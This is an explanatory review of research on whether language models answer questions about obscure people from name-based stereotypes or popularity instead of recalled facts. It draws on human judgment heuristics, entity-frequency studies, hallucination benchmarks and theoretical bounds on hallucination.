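# Do language models substitute stereotype for fact about obscure people and entities?

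## What it means to answer from a stereotype

Daniel Ceccaldi (1927–2003) was a French film actor from Meaux, east of Paris, with an Italian-sounding surname. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) tested the early language model BERT on a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts. Given a sentence about Ceccaldi's native language with the last word missing, BERT filled in "Italian". For other French-speaking actors in the benchmark, it gave Spanish (Sylvia Lopez), English (Annick Alane) and Albanian (Orane Demazis), though it gave French for Jean Marais.

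Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often give answers like these about people, places and things that rarely appear in the text they learned from. The answers are specific and fluent, and researchers call them hallucinations when they are false or unsupported. One explanation is that the model relies on a surface cue, which is information in the wording of the question (here, the form of a name), rather than on anything it has stored about the person. Psychologists have a well-developed account of people doing something similar when they judge by resemblance to a type. It is hard to establish whether that account fits language models, because a sensible guess from a name and a stereotyped guess are often the same word.

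A correct answer can also come from a stereotype. Poerner and colleagues imagine a quiz contestant who seems well informed after giving French as the native language of Jean Marais, but then wrongly gives Italian for Ceccaldi. Jean is a typical French name, so the contestant may have guessed both answers from the names, and a score of one out of two would overstate what the contestant knows.

### How a model arrives at an answer

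A language model learns by predicting words. BERT learned to predict hidden words in a passage from the words around them, and the models behind today's chatbots learn to predict the next word from the words before it. In both cases, the model assigns a probability to each word that could fill the place, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the word actually in the text more probable. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri, Slater and colleagues, 2023) gives an everyday example of such prediction. ChatGPT completed "After lunch, I will need to get back to" with "work", but suggested "my weekend plans" when the prompt added that the day was Saturday.

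A model completes a sentence about Ceccaldi's native language in the same way. Training has no separate step for facts, and some word is always the most probable, however little the training text contained about the person. In many experiments, researchers take the most probable word at each step, which is called greedy decoding. A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or replying that it doesn't know, but only if its training has made such a reply more probable than a guess.

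In most of this research, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Daniel Ceccaldi, native language, French). The question supplies the subject and relation, and the model must supply the object. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses triples that link films to their directors, songs to their performers and basketball players to the cities where they were born.

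A long-tail entity is a person, place or thing that a model's training text rarely mentions. The term comes from the shape of the distribution, in which a few entities get many mentions and a very large number get hardly any. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted a random sample of entities by how many statements the public database Wikidata holds about each one, then split the list into high, middle and low groups of exponentially growing size to mirror that shape. Researchers use measures such as Wikidata statements and Wikipedia page views as proxies for pretraining frequency, which is how often an entity or fact appears in the text a model first trained on, because most developers keep that text private.

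### Judging by resemblance

The psychological account goes back to *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), in which Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people often judge how likely someone is to belong to a class by how closely the person resembles it. They called this the representativeness heuristic. Their example is Steve, a shy, tidy man with a passion for detail. People asked to rank Steve's possible occupations by probability put them in the same order as people who rank them by similarity, and librarian ranks high on both lists. But farmers far outnumber librarians, which should raise the estimated probability that Steve is a farmer. Judging by resemblance ignores this base rate, the share of the population that has an attribute before any cue about the individual is considered.

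Nearly three decades later, in the 2002 chapter *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick gave a general account of how such heuristics work, which they called attribute substitution. Kahneman explained in his Nobel Prize lecture that year that a person assesses a target attribute by substituting a related one "that comes more readily to mind", and so answers an easier question than the one asked. In Ceccaldi's case, the hard question is what language he grew up speaking, and the easier one is what language such a name is typical of.

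The lecture describes a strict test of the idea. Participants read a sketch of Tom W., a fictitious graduate student with a need for order, a mechanical writing style and little feel for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each, another ranked them by how likely he was to be in each, and a third estimated how many students each field had. The experimenters had written the sketch to fit the less populated fields, so resemblance and base rate were negatively correlated (−0.65). They also told the participants who judged probability that the sketch was based on personality tests of doubtful validity, which was a reason to give it little weight. Even so, the rankings by probability matched those by resemblance almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97.

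The notion of "typical" needs a definition before anyone can calculate with it. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, supply one. A trait is representative of a group when it is much more common in that group than in a comparison group, which they express as a ratio:

P(trait | group) / P(trait | everyone else)

A trait can score high on this ratio and still be rare. Red hair is typical of the Irish by this measure, although only about 10% of them have it. Being over 65 is typical of Floridians, although only about 17% of them are that old, because Florida differs most from the rest of the United States in that age bracket. In Bordalo and colleagues' model, people hold roughly accurate information in memory, but distinctive traits come to mind first and so get too much weight. The researchers describe this as attribute substitution, in which people who are asked how hair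 colour is distributed among the Irish instead answer which hair colour sets the Irish apart.

It is unclear what "coming to mind" would mean for a language model. Suri and colleagues point out that a model lacks the cognitive and emotional processes that psychologists usually use to explain human heuristics, and suggest that patterns in language might be enough to produce the same effects. Here, representativeness in a model means that its answers follow typicality and give too little weight to base rates. We can test for this pattern without knowing what happens inside the model.

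### Four sources of an answer

A model's answer about an obscure person can come from at least four places.

In the simplest case, recall, the model retrieves a fact it stored from its training text. But a model can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to the missing name. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions (which band played its first concert at this club, and where did this band play its first concert). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet without step-by-step reasoning they could not recall 25–33%. Rare facts were only a few percentage points less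 likely than popular ones to be stored, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. So a model may guess from a name even when it has stored the right answer. This may not apply to most people, since every fact in the test came from a Wikipedia page and most people do not have one.

The next possibility is that the model guesses by weighing the cue against the base rate. It has no information about Ceccaldi himself, but its output reflects how often people with such names speak Italian and how common Italian is in the relevant population. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, prescribes this. Economists call the social version statistical discrimination, and Bordalo and colleagues treat it as the main rival to their own account because it makes a stereotype a rational belief about averages. Such a guess can be wrong about the individual, and may be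 unfair to that person, but it involves no error in probabilistic reasoning.

A representativeness guess uses the same cue as a Bayesian guess but gives too little weight to the base rate. Both are based on the name, and a single answer rarely shows which one produced it.

Finally, a model may give the best-known candidate answer whatever the cues suggest. This is closer to what Tversky and Kahneman called availability, judging by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, people who heard a list of well-known men and women judged that it had more names of whichever sex had the more famous names. Ni and colleagues report something comparable in GPT-3.5, an older model. Between about 40% and 70% of its wrong answers, depending on the subject, named an entity more popular than the correct one, such as a better-known film director. They measured popularity by the number of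 Wikipedia language editions that cover the entity. The effect was strongest for the birthplaces of basketball players, where the median wrong city had 186 editions and the median correct one 75, and where the same cities came up repeatedly. For film directors, the median wrong answer had only 5 editions and the median correct one 21.

More recent evidence points in the same general direction. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions and found, under adversarial conditions, a correlation of −0.89 between the popularity of the chosen option and whether it was correct. The correlation may be that strong partly because of the design, if the popular options in those questions were mostly wrong. Favouring popular options is also hard to distinguish from sensible guessing, because big cities are famous and many people come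 from them. A model that says every unknown basketball player comes from Chicago might be favouring a famous answer or following the base rate.

The published scheme closest to this one comes from *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024). It distinguishes exact fact recall, "heuristics recall" (any confident answer based on a surface cue), guesswork (an answer of the right kind that changes when the question is reworded) and ordinary text that states no fact. For example, a model that says the writer Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden may have stored that fact, or may have gone by her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which earlier researchers had treated as recall, and judged that 510 of them probably rested on heuristics. However, "heuristics recall" does not separate guesses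 that respect base rates from guesses that ignore them, and the question about stereotypes depends on that difference.

### The Ceccaldi question with numbers

Some invented numbers make the difference concrete. Suppose that among French film actors 95% are native speakers of French and 5% are native speakers of Italian. Suppose also that 5% of the French speakers have Italian-sounding names, and 80% of the Italian speakers do. In a population of 10,000 such actors, the 9,500 French speakers include 475 with Italian-sounding names and the 500 Italian speakers include 400. So among the 875 actors with Italian-sounding names, French speakers are still a slight majority:

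P(French | name) = (0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.0475 / 0.0875 ≈ 54%

An Italian-sounding name is 16 times as common among the Italian speakers as among the French speakers (80% against 5%), so anyone who judges purely by resemblance will answer Italian. But the base rate favours French by 19 to 1, which slightly outweighs the evidence from the name, so French is the more likely answer.

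In the model of Bordalo and colleagues, a small distortion is enough to change the answer. Here the group is actors with Italian-sounding names and the comparison group is all other actors. Italian is the native language of 46% of the group and about 1% of the others, a ratio of roughly 42. For French the ratio is about 0.55. One version of the model multiplies each true probability by its ratio raised to a power θ, then rescales the results to sum to one. With θ = 0 the judgment is accurate. With θ = 0.1 the probability of Italian rises from 46% to 56%, and with θ = 0.5 it reaches 88%. The answer is "Italian" in both distorted cases, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how strong the distortion is.

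| Source of the answer | What it depends on | Answer for "the French film actor Daniel Ceccaldi" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The stored fact | French |
| Guess weighing cue and base rate | The name, and how common each language is among French film actors | French, at 54% |
| Representativeness guess | How typical the name is of speakers of each language | Italian |
| Famous-answer default | How well known each candidate language is | Perhaps English |

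All of this assumes that the question mentions French film, but BERT's sentence contained the name and the words "native language", with no mention of film. The relevant population was then something like everyone who might appear in such a sentence. If that population had equal numbers of French and Italian speakers, and the name frequencies stayed as above, Italian would be right 16 times out of 17, so it may well have been the better guess. A guesser with a detailed knowledge of names might still have leaned towards French, because Italians usually write the first name as Daniele, and Ceccaldi is a surname in Corsica, which is part of France, as well as in Italy. Missing these cues would make BERT's guess crude, but that is a different failing from neglecting the base rate.

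### Why the direction of errors proves little

Checking whether a model's mistakes lean towards the stereotype can mislead, because they can do so even when the model makes the best guesses available. Suppose that 1,000 people share a surname, 700 from country A and 300 from country B, and that the model has no information on any of them beyond the surname. A model that always gives its most likely answer names country A every time. It is right about 700 people and wrong about 300, and all 300 errors follow the stereotype.

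A model could instead match the population by naming A at random 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. On average, it would misplace 210 people from A and 210 from B. Only half of its errors would follow the stereotype, so a test that counts the direction of errors would rate it as much less biased, even though it would make 420 errors instead of 300.

The same problem affects tests of whether models default to famous answers, which must account for how often the wrong answer was the more famous one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between pairs of scientists. In some settings, as many as 57% of the errors favoured the more famous scientist, but the wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of all the questions, so fame does not explain those errors.

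Greedy decoding turns a 70% probability into the same answer 1,000 times out of 1,000, so a tally of answers looks like an extreme stereotype even if the underlying probabilities are accurate. To detect a distortion, researchers have to look at the probabilities themselves, or change the question and see whether the answer changes as it should.

### What representativeness would look like

The most direct sign of answering from a stereotype is neglect of base rates. Tversky and Kahneman told some participants that a set of personality sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that it came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high in the first condition as in the second. Participants gave essentially the same probabilities in both. They answered 50% in both conditions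 even when the sketch, of a married man of high ability whose colleagues liked him, had no information relevant to his profession. Participants who were given no sketch used the proportions correctly.

An experimenter can give a language model the same test with a name in place of the sketch. In the Ceccaldi example, raising the share of native Italian speakers from 5% to 20% should cut the probability of French from 54% to 20%. The model's answer would not change if it guessed purely by representativeness or defaulted to the famous answer. To distinguish the two, the experimenter also has to vary the name, which would change a guess by representativeness but not a default to the famous answer. A condition with no name would show whether the model can use the base rate at all.

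Another sign of answering from a stereotype is ignoring facts about the individual. If a question adds that a man called Ceccaldi grew up in a French-speaking home, his name should hardly affect the answer. Bordalo and colleagues similarly predict from their model that people overreact to information that confirms a stereotype and ignore information that contradicts it. There is some evidence that language models ignore stated conditions. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) prompted OLMo-7B, a model with public training text, for famous people who met two conditions at once, such as a race and an occupation. The model consistently met one condition and disregarded the other, often when an alternative to the disregarded condition was more frequent in the training text (white rather than Black, for AI scientists). Because this pattern follows frequency, though, defaulting to famous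 answers would produce it as readily as relying on resemblance would.

Exaggeration beyond the true distribution is more specific to the theory. Someone who judges by representativeness overstates real differences between groups. If 70% of a surname's bearers are in country A, they might put the probability that a given bearer is there at 90%. The theory requires a real difference, which Bordalo and colleagues call the "kernel of truth". *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) applied their ratio to the political stereotypes of language models to look for this kind of exaggeration. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how people and models interpret arbitrary stimuli, and how they expect other social groups to interpret them. People exaggerated differences that existed, while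 the models produced differences that had no basis in the human groups' answers. The models' differences are stereotypes in the everyday sense, but the theory does not predict them because it only covers exaggerations of real differences.

The remaining sign is confidence that exceeds accuracy. Tversky and Kahneman found that people are very sure of a prediction when a description fits the stereotype well, even if the description is scanty or unreliable, and called this the illusion of validity. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If it names country A for all 1,000 people and is right about 700 of them, it is calibrated at 70% confidence and overconfident at 95%. But overconfidence has many causes. Across six models, Ni and colleagues measured an average confidence of 0.765 on wrong answers, and for most of the models that confidence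 rose with the popularity of the film director or performer wrongly named. Overconfidence alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a guess by resemblance from a default to a famous name.

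## How often an entity appears in training text, and how often models get it wrong

A model would be expected to guess a fact from a name more often when its training text rarely states that fact, because the model is less likely to recall it. Researchers have tested this by comparing error rates with how often facts or entities appear in training text. Accuracy falls steeply as entities become rarer, but hallucination does not always rise, mainly because some models decline to answer more often when a question is obscure.

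### Counting documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) ran an entity linker, a program that matches mentions in a text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of text used to train several models. For each quiz question, they counted the documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the main entity in its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", those are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

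The models answered trivia questions from TriviaQA. BLOOM-176B, the largest model in the study with public training text, got 25% right when about ten documents mentioned both entities and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. The document count is a rough measure, because when the researchers read a sample of 300 of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

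The number of documents that mention the question's entity also predicted accuracy, but not among questions where that entity and the answer appeared together fewer than five times. So accuracy on a rare fact depends on how often the text connects the person with the answer. A minor actor could appear in thousands of cast lists that never give a birthplace.

Human annotators, who could read the background text, were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare things are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. Before the second run, they deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on those that had few, because the first model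 had already done badly on them. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which would explain a small part of the drop.

The study leaves out the most obscure cases. It discarded questions with no relevant documents, on the assumption that the linker had made a mistake, so it covers only facts with at least one apparent source. It also scored refusals as wrong answers, so it measured accuracy but not hallucination. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested concepts that do not exist and found that models treat them much as they treat rare ones.

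### Wrong answers and missing answers

When a model's training text is private, researchers can count documents in a public corpus instead. Kandpal and colleagues found that counts for the same questions agreed closely across five public corpora, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Most later researchers have used the entity's popularity as a simpler proxy. Popularity is easy to obtain, but it doesn't measure how often the fact in question has been written down.

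In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) ranked entities from most to least popular and divided them into a head, a torso and a tail, each accounting for a third of total popularity. When popularity is measured by votes on the film database IMDb, the head contains 767 titles and the tail more than 7.5 million, or 99.94% of all titles. The researchers wrote about 18,000 questions from templates and used each template equally often for all three groups, so the questions ask for the same kinds of fact in each group. They told the models to reply "unsure" when they were not confident, so that wrong answers and missing answers could be counted separately. They called any answer that was wrong or partly wrong a "hallucination".

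Accuracy declined from head to tail in all the models. The share of all questions answered with a hallucination fell for GPT-4 and rose for Llama 2-70B, an open model from Meta. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Model and group | Right | Wrong | Unsure or blank | Wrong, among answers given | Wrong, among questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
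| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 37% | 39% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% | 20% |
| Llama 2-70B, head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% | 36% |
| Llama 2-70B, tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 86% | 41% |

GPT-4 abstained far more often in the tail, while Llama 2-70B abstained at almost the same rate throughout, which accounts for the opposite trends. When either model did answer, it was more likely to be wrong in the tail. GPT-4's answers about obscure entities were therefore less reliable, even though it made fewer errors about them in total. The same model can look better or worse on obscure entities depending on whether a study counts errors across all questions or only across those the model answered.

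Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, found that models hallucinated more about less frequent entities. They took the 5,000 entities that appear most often in Wikipedia, divided them into ten groups by frequency, and asked ChatGPT and a small Llama 2 model to introduce about 100 from each. GPT-4 then broke the replies into factual statements and judged whether each was true. Hallucination was lowest in the most frequent group, which accounted for over 85% of all occurrences, and rose in two steps across the less frequent groups.

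With about 100 entities in each group, the apparent steps could be chance variation around a smooth slope. Every entity was among the 5,000 most frequent in Wikipedia, so even the last group contains nothing obscure. The result suggests that errors begin to increase well before the long tail, but it doesn't show how often models get long-tail entities wrong.

### Newer models

These studies used models that are now several generations old, and some of their forecasts have not held up. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. Calderon and colleagues tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and compared facts from the least viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without step-by-step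 reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. That amounts to about 60% of all the rare facts and 84% of all the popular ones, and most of the gap comes from recall rather than storage.

Letting the model reason first raised its recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3, narrowing the gap to about 12.5 points. This matters for the question about stereotypes because the same model is more likely to guess about an obscure person when it answers without reasoning first.

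Smaller models often rank the right answer much lower. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined errors that two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B, made with at least 95% confidence. For common facts, the right answer typically ranked fifth or sixth among the words the model could produce next. For long-tail facts, its median rank was 42 in Mistral-7B and 16 in Qwen-8B.

Calderon and colleagues measured what models can recall, and left out the small share of responses that gave no answer. Leaderboards for newer models record abstention, but they seldom sort questions by popularity. The most useful is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a set of 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software, with an instruction to answer only when confident. Its hallucination rate, defined as in the last column of the table above, is the share of wrong answers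 among all questions the model did not get right. When the test launched, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, was right only 16% of the time but had a hallucination rate of 26%.

The latest results show the same separation. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), so it answers about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Those figures imply that it answers about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong, which is less than a quarter of Claude Fable 5.1's rate of wrong answers.

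Much of that difference comes from how readily each model answers. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September, on the previous version of the questions, the model attempted 93.4% of them. It was slightly more accurate than Claude Fable 5 but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%), and the two changes cancelled out in the net score. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports a similar trade-off between two OpenAI models. The older o3 answered more questions correctly overall, but GPT-5 was right more often when it attempted an answer (64.3% of the time, against 58.2% for o3).

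All these tests measure what a model can answer from memory. On *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), another set of short factual questions, models score almost perfectly when they can use tools. A chatbot that searches the web may therefore have little need to guess about anyone with a web page, but search cannot help with people nobody has written about.

### Medical codes, an apparent exception

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relation between how common a medical concept was and how often models invented an identifying number for it. The study gave Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 hospital discharge summaries with the medical terms marked, and asked for each term's number in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. Depending on the model, between 14% and 19% of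 the numbers supplied did not exist in the current US edition. The models invented numbers slightly more often for rarer concepts, but the correlation, though statistically significant, was tiny (−0.0386).

Born and colleagues took their frequencies from 100,000 discharge summaries, not from the models' training text. The terms that most often led models to invent catalogue numbers were abbreviations from routine blood tests, such as MCV (the average volume of a red blood cell). MCV appears constantly in hospital notes and probably often on the web, but its catalogue number probably appears much less often. The method used by Kandpal and colleagues would count documents containing both the term and its number. Born and colleagues counted only the concept, and such counts had already failed to predict accuracy when the pair was rare.

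They also used a narrower definition of hallucination than the other studies. They counted a number as a hallucination only if it did not exist, and treated a real number for the wrong concept as an ordinary error. With the terms marked, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right number 45% of the time and an invented one 14% of the time, so about 41% of its answers were real numbers for something else. The frequency of a concept might have a stronger effect on those errors. Questions about people have hardly any equivalent of an invented number, because a model that gives the wrong birthplace almost always names a real town.

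A code also gives a model fewer clues for guessing than a person's name does. The surname Ceccaldi suggests Italy or Corsica, but the letters MCV don't suggest any particular number. A model has to produce the number piece by piece, and the final digit is a check digit calculated from the others, so most errors make the number invalid. In most conditions, more than 99% of the invalid numbers had the wrong check digit. A nearly correct number is usually useless, whereas a model that names the right country for a birthplace is still partly right.

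The Pearson correlation may also understate the relationship. It measures how closely points follow a straight line, and because the concept counts are very uneven, a few extremely common concepts can dominate it. Kandpal and colleagues grouped their counts by powers of ten and found that accuracy rose across several of those groups. The medical result shows that a term's frequency in one kind of document poorly predicts invented codes, but it is weak evidence against the relationship between training frequency and errors about people.

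### Facts that appear once

Theoretical results also suggest that models will make errors about rare facts. Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that, under certain conditions, a model's hallucination rate has a lower bound close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the result to questions and to models that can reply "I don't know". In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model just out of pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

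The link between facts seen once and errors comes from a statistical estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It uses the share of facts seen once to estimate how many are missing. In a collection of statements that each give one person's birthday, removing a random statement leaves nothing about that person exactly when it was the only statement about them. If this is true of 20% of the statements, then about 20% of new statements from the same source should concern people whose birthdays the collection does not contain. The unavoidable errors concern these missing people, even if the model memorised every birthday it saw once.

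In the version by Kalai and colleagues, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of those examples that are the only mention of a person's birthday, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration on the responses to which the model assigns a probability above 1 in 364. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to those responses and their actual share of the source that the training text came from. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down.

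Suppose the training text has 100 million birthday statements, of which 20 million concern people who appear once. Then s is 0.20, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in this case, so the 18% minimum could not be raised by much. With one million statements and the same 20% share, the minimum falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 the formula gives no minimum above zero.

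The proof depends on several conditions:

- The facts must be arbitrary. Each person's birthday is an independent random draw from the possible dates, so other people's birthdays provide no help.
- The questions must come from the same distribution as the training text. The 20% is an average over questions that mention famous people more often than obscure ones, and a test made up entirely of obscure people would produce more errors.
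- The model must be calibrated, which is typical after pretraining but often not after the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training text contains no false statements, but relaxing this assumption would probably increase errors. For current products, the calibration condition matters most. A program that looked up a fixed list of answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be a badly calibrated model of its training text. The proof therefore does not limit how low a chatbot's hallucination rate can go, and Gemini 4 Argon has reached 4% on AA-Omniscience v1.1. Whether training that penalises wrong answers can achieve a low rate without losing correct answers is a separate question.

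Simulations support the theory. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns varied the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data and found that hallucination rose roughly in line with it. When they deliberately miscalibrated a model, hallucination no longer followed this pattern. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved hallucination in some cases.

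### From birthdays to birthplaces

A person's name gives almost no information about their birthday, so birthdays are a convenient example for the theory, which treats the wrong dates as interchangeable. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in the autumn.

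A birthplace or native language is different, because a name makes some answers more likely than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) adapted the theory to cases like this in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, a study of how models make scientific discoveries. They assumed a group of plausible candidate statements, each with a probability of being true between two limits, instead of assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If a model asserts candidates that are each 70% likely to be true, it should produce about 2.3 true statements for every false one (0.7/0.3). By the same reasoning, a model that uses surnames well should make fewer errors about the birthplaces of unknown people than about their birthdays. Its remaining errors would also tend toward places the surname suggests.

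Frequency alone cannot predict that direction. Sun and colleagues list some of GPT-4's mistakes. Asked who wrote the 1996 novel *Choke*, it named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title, instead of Stuart Woods. It said that TJ Singh, known for the film *John Carter*, was an actor, though he worked in visual effects. A count of errors by popularity treats these mistakes alike, but they may have different causes. The first looks like a default to the famous author. The second could be a sensible guess from how many people in film are actors, or a judgment about what a person in film is typically like.

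In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, models made fewer errors on pairs of scientists when at least one of the two was in the top 1% by fame. In one GPT setting, the error rate fell from 10.9% to 5.1%. Fame therefore helped to predict whether a model would make a mistake, even though a preference for famous names could not explain which mistake it made.

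## Telling recall from a guess based on a name

Researchers have tried to trace where a model's answers come from by changing the names in their questions and by examining what happens inside the model as it answers. They have established that models get credit for facts they could have guessed from a name. It is much less clear how many errors about obscure people come from such guesses.

### Removing questions with helpful names

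BERT gave its answer about Daniel Ceccaldi on a benchmark called LAMA. The researchers who built LAMA had claimed that BERT did about as well on it as a database of facts extracted automatically from text, and speculated that such models might one day replace databases. Poerner and colleagues suspected that part of BERT's score came from the names in the questions, so they used two filters to make a harder version, LAMA-UHN ("unhelpful names").

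The string-match filter deletes any question whose answer appears in the name of its subject, such as "Which company produces the Fiat Multipla?" It removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.

The person-name filter removes questions in which the person's name suggests the answer without containing it. Poerner and colleagues split each name into its parts and had BERT complete the sentence "[X] is a common name in the following language" for each part. If the person's native language was among BERT's top three answers for either part, they deleted the question. For questions about birthplaces and nationalities, they changed "language" to "city" or "country". They deleted the question about Tommy Nilsson's native language because BERT's first choice for "Nilsson" was Swedish, even though Swedish was not in its top three for "Tommy". The filter removed 58% of the questions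 about native languages and 56% of those about nationalities.

For comparison, the researchers gave BERT information about each entity from another source. A separate program had learned a vector (a list of numbers) for each Wikipedia page from the page's links and the words around them, and the researchers converted these vectors into a form BERT could use. One version of BERT received the vector instead of the name, and another received both. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each version's top answer was right.

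| Version of BERT (base size) | All questions | After the string-match filter | After both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| Vector only | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |
| Name and vector | 36.2 | 32.6 | 31.1 |

The original BERT lost 9 points in all, while the version without names lost less than one. But the string-match filter accounted for 6.9 of the 9 points, and it mostly catches cases like the Fiat, which have little to do with how people's names sound. The person-name filter lowered BERT's score by 2.1 points. It also lowered the score of the version without names by 1.0, perhaps because the deleted questions had more common answers, so only about 1.1 points of BERT's loss seem to depend on seeing the name. That figure is an average over every relation in the benchmark, and the filter applied to only seven, so the effect on those seven was larger.

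The person-name filter also removes questions only when the name suggests the right answer. It deletes the question about Jean Marais but keeps the one about Ceccaldi, whose name suggests the wrong answer. A model that guessed purely from names would do very badly on the remaining questions about people, and a model that had memorised Marais's native language would get no credit for it. A right answer on LAMA-UHN is therefore better evidence of recall, but LAMA-UHN can't show how many of BERT's original right answers were guesses.

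The answers about five French-speaking actors show that a name can still affect a model's answer when the model has other information. ERNIE and KnowBert are versions of BERT to which other researchers added entity vectors.

| Actor | Name only | Vector only | Name and vector | ERNIE | KnowBert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Marais | French | French | French | French | French |
| Daniel Ceccaldi | Italian | French | French | French | Italian |
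| Orane Demazis | Albanian | French | French | French | French |
| Sylvia Lopez | Spanish | French | Spanish | Spanish | Spanish |
| Annick Alane | English | French | French | English | English |

Only the version that wasn't given the names got all five examples right. Every model that was given Sylvia Lopez's name answered Spanish, regardless of what other information it had. Five chosen examples can't show how common this is, but they fit the idea that a typical name can outweigh better evidence about the individual.

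### Sorting answers with invented names

A model can also get a fact right without recalling it or inferring it from the name. Saynova and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "London" often follows "was born in". They call this prompt bias, and it resembles defaulting to a famous answer. Their method, PrISM, uses three tests to distinguish exact fact recall from heuristics recall, guesswork and ordinary text.

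The first check is whether the completion states a fact. If a model continues "was born in" with "the", the example can't be used to test recall. The second is whether the model gives the same answer when the prompt is reworded, for instance from "was born in" to "is originally from". To count as confident, an answer has to be among the model's top three for at least five versions of the question. An answer that appears for only one version counts as guesswork.

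The last test is whether the model could have got the answer from a surface cue. PrISM uses the same two filters as LAMA-UHN, but with a looser rule for people's names. An answer is suspect if it is among the model's top ten completions of a sentence about the city or country where the name is common. A third filter replaces the subject with a word such as "He", "She" or "It". If the answer is still among the model's top ten, the wording of the question may be enough to produce it.

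To count as exact recall, an answer has to be correct and confident, pass all three filters, and concern a subject with a reasonably popular Wikipedia page. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, met these conditions when it said Thomas Ong was a citizen of Singapore. Only 191 facts qualified for GPT-2 XL, and 580 for the smaller of two Llama 2 models. Those numbers don't measure how much the models had memorised, because the researchers set strict conditions to get clean examples.

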